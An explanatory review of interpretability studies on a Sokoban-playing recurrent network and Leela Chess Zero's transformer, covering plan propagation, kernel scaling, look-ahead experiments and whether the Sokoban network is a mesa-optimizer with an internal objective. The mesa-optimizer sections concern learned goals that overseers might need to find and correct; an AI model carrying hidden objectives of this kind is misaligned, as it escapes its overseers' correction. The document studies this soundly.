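Here h is the new hidden-state value, i is the new content (between −1 and 1), j is the share of that content that enters the memory (between 0 and 1), and μ is a constant that stands in for what the memory already held. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The output gate, o, also lies between −1 and 1, so it can reverse the sign of whatever passes through it.

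The constant μ is an approximation. To justify it, the team replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each move, and the solve rate fell by 21.3%. Doing the same to the forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory survives, lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%. Doing it to i, j, o or the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. So the simplification captures most of the computation but misses something that matters in about a fifth of the levels the network can solve.

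At a wall, the output gate can be strongly negative. When a plan arrives there, the gate turns its positive content into a negative value like the one in the corridor. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a specially made 20 × 20 level. A route grows backward from the target through the "push down" channel until it reaches a junction. It goes straight on instead of turning because the linear kernels have much larger weights than the turn kernels. It then meets a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall. A negative value appears at the second wall and travels back along the route. This weakens "push down" at the junction, and the other branch becomes active. By the tenth move, that branch has joined the route growing from the box.

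To check that the negative value caused the change, the team forced the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network did not back up, and its plan continued through the wall. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe this as making the agent ignore the wall, but the picture shows a plan, and no agent could follow it through a wall.

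A broader test used moves from 512 levels. The team selected cases where a planned step lost more than half its activation just after a neighboring square had turned negative. They made the negative value positive and checked whether the planned step still weakened. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The team notes that negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that get a box stuck. This is a reasonable explanation for the lower figure, and they suggest that filtering out such cases would raise it. Because the test began with cases that already looked like backtracking, it doesn't measure how often the network backtracks or how many levels it would fail without backtracking.

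The evidence for stopping and backtracking is therefore of a different kind from the evidence for extension and inhibition. The kernels show that a negative value would travel back along a path, but the team learned from observing and changing activations that a wall produces a strong enough negative value at the right moment.

### Scaling the kernels for larger boards

The kernels also suggest why the network fails on large boards. On a 40 × 40 version of the backtracking level, the plan fades as it spreads and does not reach beyond 10 to 15 squares. If the signal weakens a little at every square, stronger kernels should carry it farther.

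The team multiplied the kernels that read the hidden states by a constant. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 let the network solve the 40 × 40 level, but according to an appendix, 1.2 solved it and the agent got stuck at 1.4. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved a 16 × 16 zigzag level that the original network fails, and similar levels up to 25 × 25. The original network had solved simple zigzags only up to 15 × 15.

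Such a small change could matter so much, and the exact factor could matter too, because the effect compounds from square to square. Suppose a signal keeps 80% of its strength from one square to the next. After 15 squares, 3.5% is left. With kernels 1.2 times as strong, it keeps 96% at each square, and 54% is left after 15. With kernels 1.4 times as strong, it grows by 12% at each square until the gates limit it, and a poor plan might then be as hard to remove as a good one. These figures are only illustrative, since the real signal passes through several nonlinear gates.

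Scaling the hidden-state kernels improved the network's behavior on boards far larger than any in training, and a researcher who did not know that the plan spreads from square to square would have had little reason to try it. But the team scaled all of these kernels, including those that inhibit rival directions and those connected to unlabeled channels. Scaling only the kernels between path channels worked less well. The result therefore supports the idea that fading signals limit the network's reach, but it doesn't show that the plan-extension kernels alone are responsible.

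The network that solved the large levels used a 135-weight probe in place of its original fully connected layers, as in the earlier tests on larger boards. On ordinary boards, the probe picks the same action as those layers 77.9% of the time.

### Whether the account holds for every input

Attribution graphs explain a language model's output on one prompt by showing which internal features contributed to it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe such explanations as local, valid only for that prompt, and contrast them with their own "weight-level analysis that applies to all inputs".

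This is true of a single kernel. If a kernel multiplies the value on its left by 0.3 and adds the result to a gate, it does so whether the board has one box or fifty. No number of example levels could establish that the kernel does this on every board.

The addition's effect on the plan can still vary from one input to another because of the gates. Suppose the new content entering a channel's memory is 0.5 and μ is zero. The hidden-state value is then about 0.37 if the output gate is 0.8, and about −0.37 if the gate is −0.8. A kernel that raises the content would strengthen the plan in the first case and weaken it in the second, although its weights are the same. If j is close to zero, the kernel has hardly any effect. Knowing which case applies requires knowing what the other kernels are adding at that moment, which depends on the board.

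The fading plan on the 40 × 40 board shows the same limit in practice. The extension kernels are there on every board, but they fail to connect a box to its target over long distances.

Much of the evidence also comes from averages. The team derives typical extension kernels by averaging over many pairs of channels, and notes in the appendix captions that most individual kernels lack the idealized pattern. A few strong kernels can produce a clean average even if the rest add little. That would still be a mechanism, but a less uniform one than the diagram shows. The average for the winner-takes-all mechanism also weights all four gates equally, although removing the variation in the forget gate barely affected performance. A stricter test would be to replace the actual kernels with the averaged ones and see how many levels the network still solved.

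Twenty-one channels have no label. An appendix describes them as not very useful, but the main text says their activations are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels. The team thinks these channels hold heuristics that influence the plan through the path channels. If so, even a complete account of how plans spread would not be enough to predict which plan the network ends up with. Labeled channels outside the plan can also matter a great deal. Ablating one entity channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels.

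Taufeeque and colleagues list several behaviors that they cannot explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, which saves steps, but they do not know what makes it switch. Plans tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason. An account that fully covered all inputs would have to predict these cases.

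Local explanations are limited, but they help researchers avoid interference weights, which are roughly weights that serve no useful purpose but remain in the network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that this was their main motive for studying attribution graphs. Interference weights matter little in an explanation of one example, where researchers can see which connections were active. The weights alone don't show this, and Olah and colleagues consider this a central problem for explaining a model's behavior in general.

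The Sokoban network is easier in this respect, because many of its channels stand for one recognizable thing and each kernel has only nine weights. Even so, the team chose which connections to study by ranking the incoming channels by the largest amount each added to a gate at any square. That ranking depends on activations, so the kernels they read most closely were those active on the levels they looked at.

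The advantage over local explanations is narrower than the contrast implies. The kernels determine which channels can affect which others, in what direction and across how many squares, and this is the same on every level. But the claims that this activity is a plan, that walls turn it back and that it determines the agent's route rest on running the network on particular levels. Researchers might in principle work out the labels from the weights too, since the input colors and output actions have known meanings, but they would have to trace connections through several nonlinear layers and roughly 800,000 fully connected weights.

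### The same mechanism in other training runs

To check whether the mechanism was an accident of one training run, the team examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points. They again labeled the channels from activations, this time with an automated procedure, and then averaged the kernels. They found between 28 and 36 channels for box or agent movement in the new networks. All four had extension kernels that pass activity forward and backward along a line.

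The evidence for inhibition is slightly weaker. According to the paper's text, most of the networks show the winner-takes-all pattern, but according to the figure caption, all of them do. The channel counts also depend on the method. The original network has 31 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels in this comparison, but 20 and 10 in the main labeling. The general pattern evidently survives such differences, so it is unlikely to have come from the choice of labels for a few channels.

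The new networks share the original's architecture and training, so they cannot show whether other kinds of network would learn the same algorithm. Convolution already favors rules that work from one square to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a transformer, a residual network, or a DRC trained on another game might learn something different. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) looked for plans in several other recurrent Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. Its results suggest that a shallower network plans less within each update and compensates over the following moves. The study used Bush and colleagues' probing method, so it found signs of plans in the activations but did not trace the kernels that build them.

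## Whether the Sokoban network has a goal of its own

In the kernel study, Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work on the Sokoban network "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. The word "agentic" distinguishes the claim from earlier work arguing that transformers carry out linear regression on the examples in their input, which would be optimization but not really the behavior of an agent.

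The argument that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer is that it has an internal planning process, and that the activations of its path channels, which mark planned moves, work like a learned value function. Both the kernels and the interventions provide good evidence for the planning process. It is much less certain that the activations work like a value function, and the argument depends on this because a mesa-optimizer needs an objective as well as a plan.

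### Path activations as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a position onward. An appendix to the kernel study uses the term more loosely, for whatever determines which plan a search algorithm chooses. In A*, for example, it is the length of the finished path. Almost any mechanism for selecting a plan could count as a value function in this sense, so it matters what the path activations track.

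Positive activation spreads from the targets, where the agent earns its rewards. The evidence is in the weights, where the combined encoder kernels respond to a target by activating the squares from which a box could be pushed toward it. But similar kernels also start paths at boxes and at the agent, which give no reward by themselves. In one example position, the encoder and the channels that mark targets contribute negatively at the target's own square, which keeps the path from running past it. High activation therefore indicates that a square is on a possible route, and it indicates only indirectly that the route leads to reward.

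Negative activation spreads from obstacles. The evidence comes mostly from recorded activations and from interventions that made the negative values positive, which stopped many plans from weakening. The training reward contains no special penalty for walls, so a negative value at a wall reflects an impossible move rather than a penalized one. A classical planner would handle this in its transition model, the part that determines which moves are possible and where they lead. Taufeeque and colleagues also use a transition model to explain how walls stop a plan, but they treat the negative values as information about reward once those values travel back along the path. This is reasonable because a blocked route earns nothing, but the network could turn back from walls without estimating any reward.

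### Making the network take the longer path

The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, so a value function that matched the training reward would favor short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels do not represent this penalty. They think the network usually picks short routes only because those routes connect first.

Suppose a path grows from both the box and the target, by one square at each end per update. A gap of seven squares closes after four updates, and a gap of 13 after seven. When the shorter path is complete, the longer one is still missing five squares. The shorter path can then suppress the longer one without any part of the network having to compare their lengths.

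To test this, the team built a level with two routes from a box to a target, a left one of length 13 and a right one of length 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state, except for the last two squares of each. This activation intervention removed the shorter route's usual head start. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. The team attributes the longer path's higher activation to the kernels that extend paths in a straight line. When they omitted the last three squares on the left and the last two on the right, the shorter route won.

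The longer route incurs about 0.6 more in step penalties, not counting any extra steps to get behind the box. So the network settled on the plan with less reward, and changing the gap by one square reversed the result. This is good evidence that timing and activation strength can determine which route the network takes, regardless of the routes' total length.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the path channels contain no information about length. It used one level and a starting state that would rarely arise in ordinary play, because a path of 13 squares would normally be far behind one of seven. A weak preference for short plans may also have been outweighed by the advantage of a straight approach. Repeating the test on many levels, with equally straight approaches, would distinguish between these possibilities.

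The network has an output that estimates future reward, called the value head. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it "likely counts" the active squares in the path channels, but this is a conjecture that they do not test in the appendices. One could test it by adding squares to a planned path and checking whether the estimate falls by roughly the step penalty for each one added.

Even if the conjecture is right, it would not give the planner an objective. The training algorithm uses the value head's estimate to measure how well the agent is doing, but during play the agent's moves come from a separate output. The path activations therefore determine the route, not the reward estimate, and they seem to reflect the step penalty little or not at all. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference from the training reward benign, which seems fair because the agent still delivers boxes to targets.

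### The case for calling it a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues give planning algorithms as an example of optimizers. They imagine a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and searches for those that lead to a desired result. The Sokoban network does much of this. Its kernels encode where a push moves a box, it forms plans before the agent moves, these plans control the agent's actions, and it can replace routes that run into walls. It also does this in unfamiliar layouts, with the targets in new places.

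The missing step penalty also doesn't necessarily rule out search. Breadth-first search explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, until it reaches the goal. The first route it finds is the shortest, even though it never compares the lengths of finished routes. If that counts as search, a network that usually follows the first path to connect could count too.

### The case that it only extends and selects paths

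However, breadth-first search explicitly checks whether it has reached the goal. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective "explicitly represented within the system", which is more than a check of this kind. In the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, no step scores a whole plan. The mechanism selects the more active of the competing directions at each square.

The kernel study describes this competition as choosing the plans with the highest value. But its only measure of value is the activation that decides the winner, so the winning plan has the highest value almost by definition. The experiment with the longer path shows how far this measure can be from value in the usual sense.

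On this view, training shaped a set of local rules that extend paths, turn them back at walls and suppress competing paths. The rules produce good plans because networks with worse rules earned less reward. The reward would then explain why the network has these rules, but the network would not represent any objective when it applies them.

The best sign that the network evaluates outcomes comes from one level, where Bush and colleagues saw a box's planned route change when the original route would have blocked the agent. If it did so for that reason, the network would need some way to register how one push affects the rest of the puzzle. The kernel study does not trace how the network detects conflicts between boxes, but the channels that the team could not label might be involved. The case for a mesa-optimizer would be much stronger if researchers found a signal in those channels that rated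 the position a plan would lead to, and showed that the network used it to choose between plans.

The evidence so far supports calling the network a planner more than it supports saying that it has an objective of its own. This does not settle how such a network would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In a forum discussion, one critic of their paper doubted that trained networks, or human minds, are enough like programs that we should expect them to contain an explicit search algorithm.

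### How the researchers' wording changed

Taufeeque and colleagues presented the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer before the work on its kernels. In their 2024 blog post about pacing, they wrote that research on mesa-optimizers had lacked a clear-cut example "until now". The evidence in the post was entirely behavioral, although the definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns a network's internal algorithm.

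Readers raised this problem in the comments. One asked how the team knew that the network used the extra time to search and not just to compute better features of the current position. Another doubted that it would behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that consistently chooses whatever it ranks highest. One of the researchers, replying to a more enthusiastic reader, called the network "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and said it remained to be seen how good.

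The team's technical descriptions have been more cautious. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, but that they could not rule out heuristics that take several steps.

The first version of the kernel study had "learned search" in its title, while the conference version's title refers to planning. The conference abstract describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model", and mentions neither a value function nor mesa-optimizers. The conference slides make a stronger claim, calling the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say it has only "sort of a value function". They define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion for evaluating them. By that definition, a network must have such a criterion to be an optimizer, and "sort of" qualifies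 the claim that this network has one.

### A network that fills dead ends

A simpler network shows how much depends on the definition. In February 2023, a researcher at FAR.AI was looking for examples of mesa-optimizers and trained a recurrent convolutional network to color in the path between two marked squares of a maze. The training mazes were 9 × 9, and the researcher then ran the network on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. From these pictures, the researcher inferred roughly the following algorithm:

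1. Mark the two endpoints as positive and all dead ends as negative.
2. Spread these marks along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all but one of the corridors. If they are all negative, continue with a negative mark. If one is positive, continue with a positive mark.

For example, at a T-junction with a dead end on one side, a negative mark arrives from the dead end and a positive one from the starting square. The junction becomes positive, and the path continues along the remaining corridor. This is a known maze-solving method called dead-end filling. The evidence that the network uses it comes from inspecting its outputs by eye, without analyzing the weights or intervening on the network.

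The researcher called the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but thought its range of goals was too narrow for researchers to learn much from it about more capable mesa-optimizers. This work led to the research on the Sokoban network, which has a similar mechanism. In both networks, positive values spread from the ends of a route, negative values spread from places the route cannot go, and the same local rules apply at every square.

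The maze network has no routes to rank, because its mazes have no loops and only one route connects any two squares. It finds that route by eliminating the other paths. Both this network and the Sokoban network are optimizers if an optimizer only has to be able to connect any endpoints. If an optimizer has to score alternatives against an objective, the maze network doesn't qualify, and the Sokoban network is a borderline case, because it can represent two competing routes at once but may choose between them by activation strength alone.

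*Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a category between these extremes, consisting of models whose heuristics approximate parts of optimization without being "clean" the way Monte Carlo tree search is, which builds an explicit tree of possible move sequences and estimates how good each branch is. The Sokoban network fits this category well. Some definitions are broader. On one view from a forum debate, any generally intelligent agent would be a mesa-optimizer by definition, because it can learn quickly. The term would then reveal very little about how the agent works inside.

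For safety research, it may matter more whether a network contains a goal that someone can find and change. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language model agents search internally, researchers will be able to "find, audit, and correct their goals". The Sokoban network's plans lead to targets partly because its encoder kernels start paths there, and they favor short routes because of how the paths grow, so the network may have no single objective to edit. Researchers could test this directly by changing the encoder kernels so that paths start from another kind of square, then checking whether the agent delivers its boxes there. The kernel study's experiments changed the network's plans and the strength of its kernels, but none was designed to give it a different goal.

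## Leela Chess Zero: three experiments on look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that competes with Stockfish to be the strongest in the world. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined one of its networks, which has 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. They asked whether the network picks its moves only by recognizing promising features of the current position, or whether it also uses look-ahead, which they define as representing moves it would make later and choosing the present move based on them.

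The full engine combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and ran the network once per position, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass through its layers. The network is strong even without search. A bot running a slightly smaller Leela network this way has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

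The network learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It could have learned to match those results by recognizing patterns or by looking ahead. The released version takes earlier positions from the game as input along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current position, because they planned to alter positions and could not easily invent a matching history for each. The fine-tuned network plays as well as the original.

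### How information moves between squares

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. A language model keeps a list of activations for each token of text, and Leela's network keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the board's 64 squares, which it updates in 15 layers. At the start, a square's list records what stands there and which other squares a piece could reach from it in one move. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in them.

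Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. The square that receives information is the query square, and those that may supply it are the key squares. A head first scores how well each key square j matches the query square i:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

It then turns the 64 scores for a query square into shares that add up to 1:

attention(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, 64))]

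The query square receives a mixture in those proportions:

output at i = attention(i, 1) × W_V x₁ + … + attention(i, 64) × W_V x₆₄

Here xᵢ is the list of activations at square i, and d is the length of the two lists being compared, which is 32 in this network. If one key square has a score of 5 and the other 63 have scores of 0, about 70% of the query square's mixture comes from that key square. If the score is 2, the share drops to about 10%.

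The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are weights, while the attention shares are activations. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 shares, so the 360 heads compute about 1.5 million per position.

*Transformer Progress* (2024), by the Leela team (Lc0), points out that attention can move information from one corner of the board to the opposite corner in one step, while a convolutional network needs at least seven.

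### Which puzzles the claim covers

One puzzle from the paper illustrates all three experiments. The black king is on h8, and White's queen prevents it from moving to g8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal move is to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the target square is g6 for the first and second moves and h4 for the third.

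They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which the best line of play, or principal variation, is at least three moves long. To filter the puzzles, they used a second network, a small convolutional one with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

1. The small network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
2. The small network gives the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%.
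3. Leela's network gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions. The first removes puzzles that simple pattern recognition can solve. The other two ensure that each puzzle has one predictable line to look for inside the network. Because Leela's network must find every move when shown each position separately, it would play the third move if the game got that far.

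Because they filtered the puzzles, Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead plays an important role in many tactically complex positions. Jenner (2024), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The team first tried unfiltered tactical puzzles and found noisy, often small effects, which became cleaner once they removed the easy puzzles. They chose the exact thresholds by inspecting puzzles, not by tuning them to the results, but the reported averages still cover only positions selected to make look-ahead likely.

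The puzzles are also "hard" only by the standard of a very weak network. The first condition applies to the solver's last move too, so in the example the small network gave at most a 10% probability to an immediate checkmate. A reader of the post said they would play the whole combination instantly in a fast game. Passing the filter therefore does not prove that a puzzle requires calculating ahead.

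Sacrifices like the one in the example are overrepresented in the filtered puzzles. The first two moves have the same target square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, and most effects are much weaker when the target squares differ. The filter also removes every puzzle that the network gets wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later repeated the analyses on puzzles that the network solves internally but answers wrongly.

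### Patching one square at a time

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each puzzle position so that the original best move no longer worked. They then patched activations from the altered position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. If a patch lowered the probability the network gave to the original best move, the activations at that square had held information that the move depended on.

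A drastic alteration would change activations everywhere, so the team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced the best move's probability to below 10% in Leela's network but hardly lowered it in the small network. From these, they picked the one that changed the small network's output least. The experiment therefore targets whatever in the position strongly affects the large network's output but has little effect on the small one's.

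In the example, the altered square is h6. A pawn there would block the rook's check from h4 and make the sacrifice pointless. In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the two positions differ there. In a late layer, patching g6 has the largest effect, also as expected, because the network computes the score for the knight's move partly from that square's activations.

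In a middle layer, however, the most important square is h4. Neither player has moved there yet, and the square looks the same in both positions, so its activations can differ only because information has reached it from elsewhere on the board.

The pattern holds on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured how much patching lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

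This comparison is demanding because it sets the third move's target, a single square fixed in advance, against the best of about 61 other squares in each puzzle. If target squares mattered only because they tend to be in busy parts of the board, some other busy square should often have matched them.

The effect varies a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles show no effect at all, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these and could find a reason for each, but Jenner conceded that these explanations might not convince readers. The team also does not know why the opponent's move shows no similar effect, or why the network seems to store information mainly on the square where a piece lands and not on the one where it starts.

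The conference version of the paper repeats the interventions but measures their effects on the network's estimated chance of winning instead of its choice of move. Jenner and colleagues found similar effects, as expected, because the same 15 layers feed both outputs.

### One attention entry out of 1.5 million

If h4 holds information that the network needs for its first move, something has to carry that information to g6. To find it, the team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. L12H12, the 12th head in the 12th layer, had by far the largest average effect.

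They then looked at this head's attention pattern. The entry with the first move's target square as the query and the third move's target square as the key was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of the head's 4,096 entries. In the example, this entry determines how much information the head moves from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to that of an earlier one.

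In the next test, setting this one entry to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting all the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network fits the first experiment, in which the third move's target was important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target replaced it after layer 12.

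This is strong evidence that the connection matters in some puzzles, but it is not the only mechanism. In the others, removing it lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so other heads may carry similar information or the network may find the move without it. The experiment also shows that useful information passes from h4 to g6, but not what that information is. It might be "a rook on h4 would be checkmate" or only "h4 is available".

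The result also depends on the type of puzzle. When the first two moves have different target squares, setting the 4,095 other entries to zero has more effect than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may do something else in these puzzles. They tested whether it sends information from the third move's target to the second's, but removing that connection had even less effect. The evidence that L12H12 links future moves to the present one therefore comes mainly from puzzles in which the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

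### Heads that follow one kind of piece

Information about a future move is of little use unless the network can also work out what the move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues looked for this ability in "piece-movement heads", attention heads whose patterns resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. A rook head, for example, lets a square receive information mainly from squares that a rook could reach from it. They found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting attention patterns in randomly chosen positions.

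These labels are approximate. In a larger Leela network, the Lc0 team found a head that usually picks out the opposing pieces able to move to a given square, but in one position it wrongly treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6. The team suspects that the head uses a shortcut, selecting squares that are the right distance away and hold the right type of piece.

To test whether the heads help with future moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. If the example had been included, they would have zeroed every entry in the 29 rook heads that carries information out of h4, except the one leading to d4, where the rook starts. The network could still have represented the rook's move to h4, but these heads could not have passed other squares, such as the king's, information about what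 a rook on h4 would do.

The team tested only puzzles with a best line longer than three moves, so that there were further consequences to work out after the third. The example was not among them. In 60% of these puzzles, the ablation lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

The first control is more informative because it keeps the same important square but changes the kind of movement. The large effect therefore depends on a match between the square and the piece that will go there two moves later, and cannot come simply from cutting off that square.

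Even so, the heads are not specialized for planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) found that similar heads in a later chess transformer keep attention patterns that match a piece type's moves even when no piece of that type is left on the board. The heads probably provide general information about how squares are connected, which the network can use for present threats as well as future ones. Jenner and colleagues agree that the heads likely have many simpler uses.

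### A probe for the third move

The interventions show that the third move's target square is important, but not that the network records which move comes third. For this, Jenner and colleagues used activation reading. They trained a probe that takes the activations at the first move's target, t₁, and scores every square y as a possible target for the third:

score for y = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

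Here h stands for the activations after a chosen layer, U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and c is a learned bias. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in an attention head. In the example, the probe compares the activations at g6 with those at each of the 64 squares, and is right if h4 scores highest. A second probe with its own matrices then starts from h4 and should identify d4 as the square the rook comes from.

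The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the correct target square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer, so the network's computation makes the third move easier to extract.

The probe has about 49,000 weights in U and V, roughly 300 times as many as the single-square probes that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban network. The random copy shows that this probe can't predict the third move from a scrambled version of the board. But the probe could still be combining useful features, such as which squares are safe for a rook, into a prediction that the network itself never makes. The filter also helps the probe by removing puzzles whose third move would be hard to predict.

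Jenner acknowledged in the interview with Filan that the probe alone would not support claims about the network's mechanism. The interventions are harder to dismiss, but connecting them to future moves takes more interpretation. The case for look-ahead therefore rests on all three experiments pointing to the same square.

Jenner's team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made the chess network choose a different move. Jenner told Filan that removing the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size. In the Sokoban studies, by contrast, researchers used their probes to steer the agent toward a different plan.

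### Look-ahead or a very detailed pattern

A reader of Jenner's post argued that the experiments could not distinguish look-ahead from recognition of patterns that span several moves. Using the same puzzle, the reader suggested that the network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could later learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4.

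Such a network's move would also depend on whether h4 is available, so disturbing h4 would harm its play. The difference would appear in unfamiliar positions. A network whose training included no example of a piece blocking the mate in this way would get the puzzle wrong, while one that worked out the moves would find the block using what it had learned about how bishops move in general.

Jenner replied that the two possibilities lie on a spectrum. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, to any rook mate along the h-file, to every rook mate, or to still more cases. Jenner placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention results are evidence of mechanisms shared by a broad range of positions.

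The shared heads are good evidence against the idea that the network has memorized each pattern separately, since L12H12 and the piece-movement heads contribute to thousands of different puzzles. They are weaker evidence against the idea that many patterns use the same general parts. The reader proposed a training experiment to test for look-ahead. A network would learn to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, but the checkmate examples would leave out one tactical pattern. If the network looked ahead, it should still recognize mates that use that pattern, based on the moves it had learned. Jenner thought it might recognize them even without looking ahead if both predictions relied on the same layers, so the test might be inconclusive.

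### Why none of this is weight reading

Every step in the three experiments starts with a board position. Jenner and colleagues found L12H12 by patching heads, saw in recorded attention patterns that it connects the two target squares, and identified the piece-movement heads by looking at attention in sample positions. The ablations set attention entries, which are activations, to zero. The probe has its own weights, but the team drew no conclusions from the values of the network's weights.

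They came closest when they designed the probe. Before the last term that Leela's network adds, and apart from a constant factor, the score that L12H12 gives to the connection from h4 to g6 is:

(W_Q h_g6) · (W_K h_h4) = h_g6ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) h_h4

The formula printed in the paper puts the third move's target on the query side, which contradicts the paper's text. The matrix in parentheses consists only of weights. The probe has the same form, but replaces the head's two matrices with learned matrices U and V of the same size. Jenner and colleagues considered using the head's own score to predict the third move, but trained new matrices because the network's training had not optimized the head for that task.

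The probe's form is therefore based on the head, but its accuracy is weak evidence about the values in W_Q and W_K. The paper's appendix states that the part of the attention pattern produced by queries and keys is enough to read off the third move's target. It gives no separate accuracy for the head's original matrices, so this claim seems to rest on the trained probe.

Using the original matrices would have tied the result more closely to the network, but the prediction would still have required activations from each puzzle. A researcher could instead read the weights by decomposing W_Qᵀ W_K without any activations. Singular value decomposition, which Oozeer and colleagues applied to their maze probe, would split it into at most 32 pairs, each linking a pattern at the query square to one at the key square. The researcher would then need to find out what the patterns represent, as in the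 maze and Sokoban studies.

Even that would cover only half of what the head does. A draft tutorial on the experiments, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), points out that the query and key matrices select which information a head moves, while other matrices determine what it computes from that information. A full account of L12H12 would also have to include W_V and the matrix that writes the result back to the receiving square.

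Tracing the patterns back to the board would be harder than in the Sokoban network, where Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the encoder's linear steps into a single kernel. Every layer of Leela's network applies a nonlinear rescaling to each square's whole list of activations, so the weights of successive layers can't simply be multiplied together.

### What smolgen adds to the scores

A module called smolgen creates a further obstacle. The Leela team introduced it because the importance of a connection between two squares depends on the rest of the position. A bishop's influence on a distant square, for example, matters more on an open board than on one full of blocked pawns. Smolgen adds a term to every attention score:

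score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d + s(i, j)

In the version that Lc0 describes, smolgen computes s by first reducing each square's activations to a list of 32 numbers. It joins the lists from all 64 squares into one list of 2,048 and compresses it to 256 numbers that summarize the whole board. It then converts this summary into another list of 256 numbers for each head, and a matrix shared by the whole network turns that list into 4,096 extra scores, one for each pair of squares.

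Suppose that W_Q and W_K give h4 a score of 5 for the query square g6 and give every other square a score of 0. A researcher would predict from these weights and the activations at the squares that g6 receives 70% of its information from h4. But if smolgen subtracts 3 from the score for h4, the share falls to 10%. A change on the far side of the board could cause this subtraction without affecting what the query and key matrices compute for h4 and g6.

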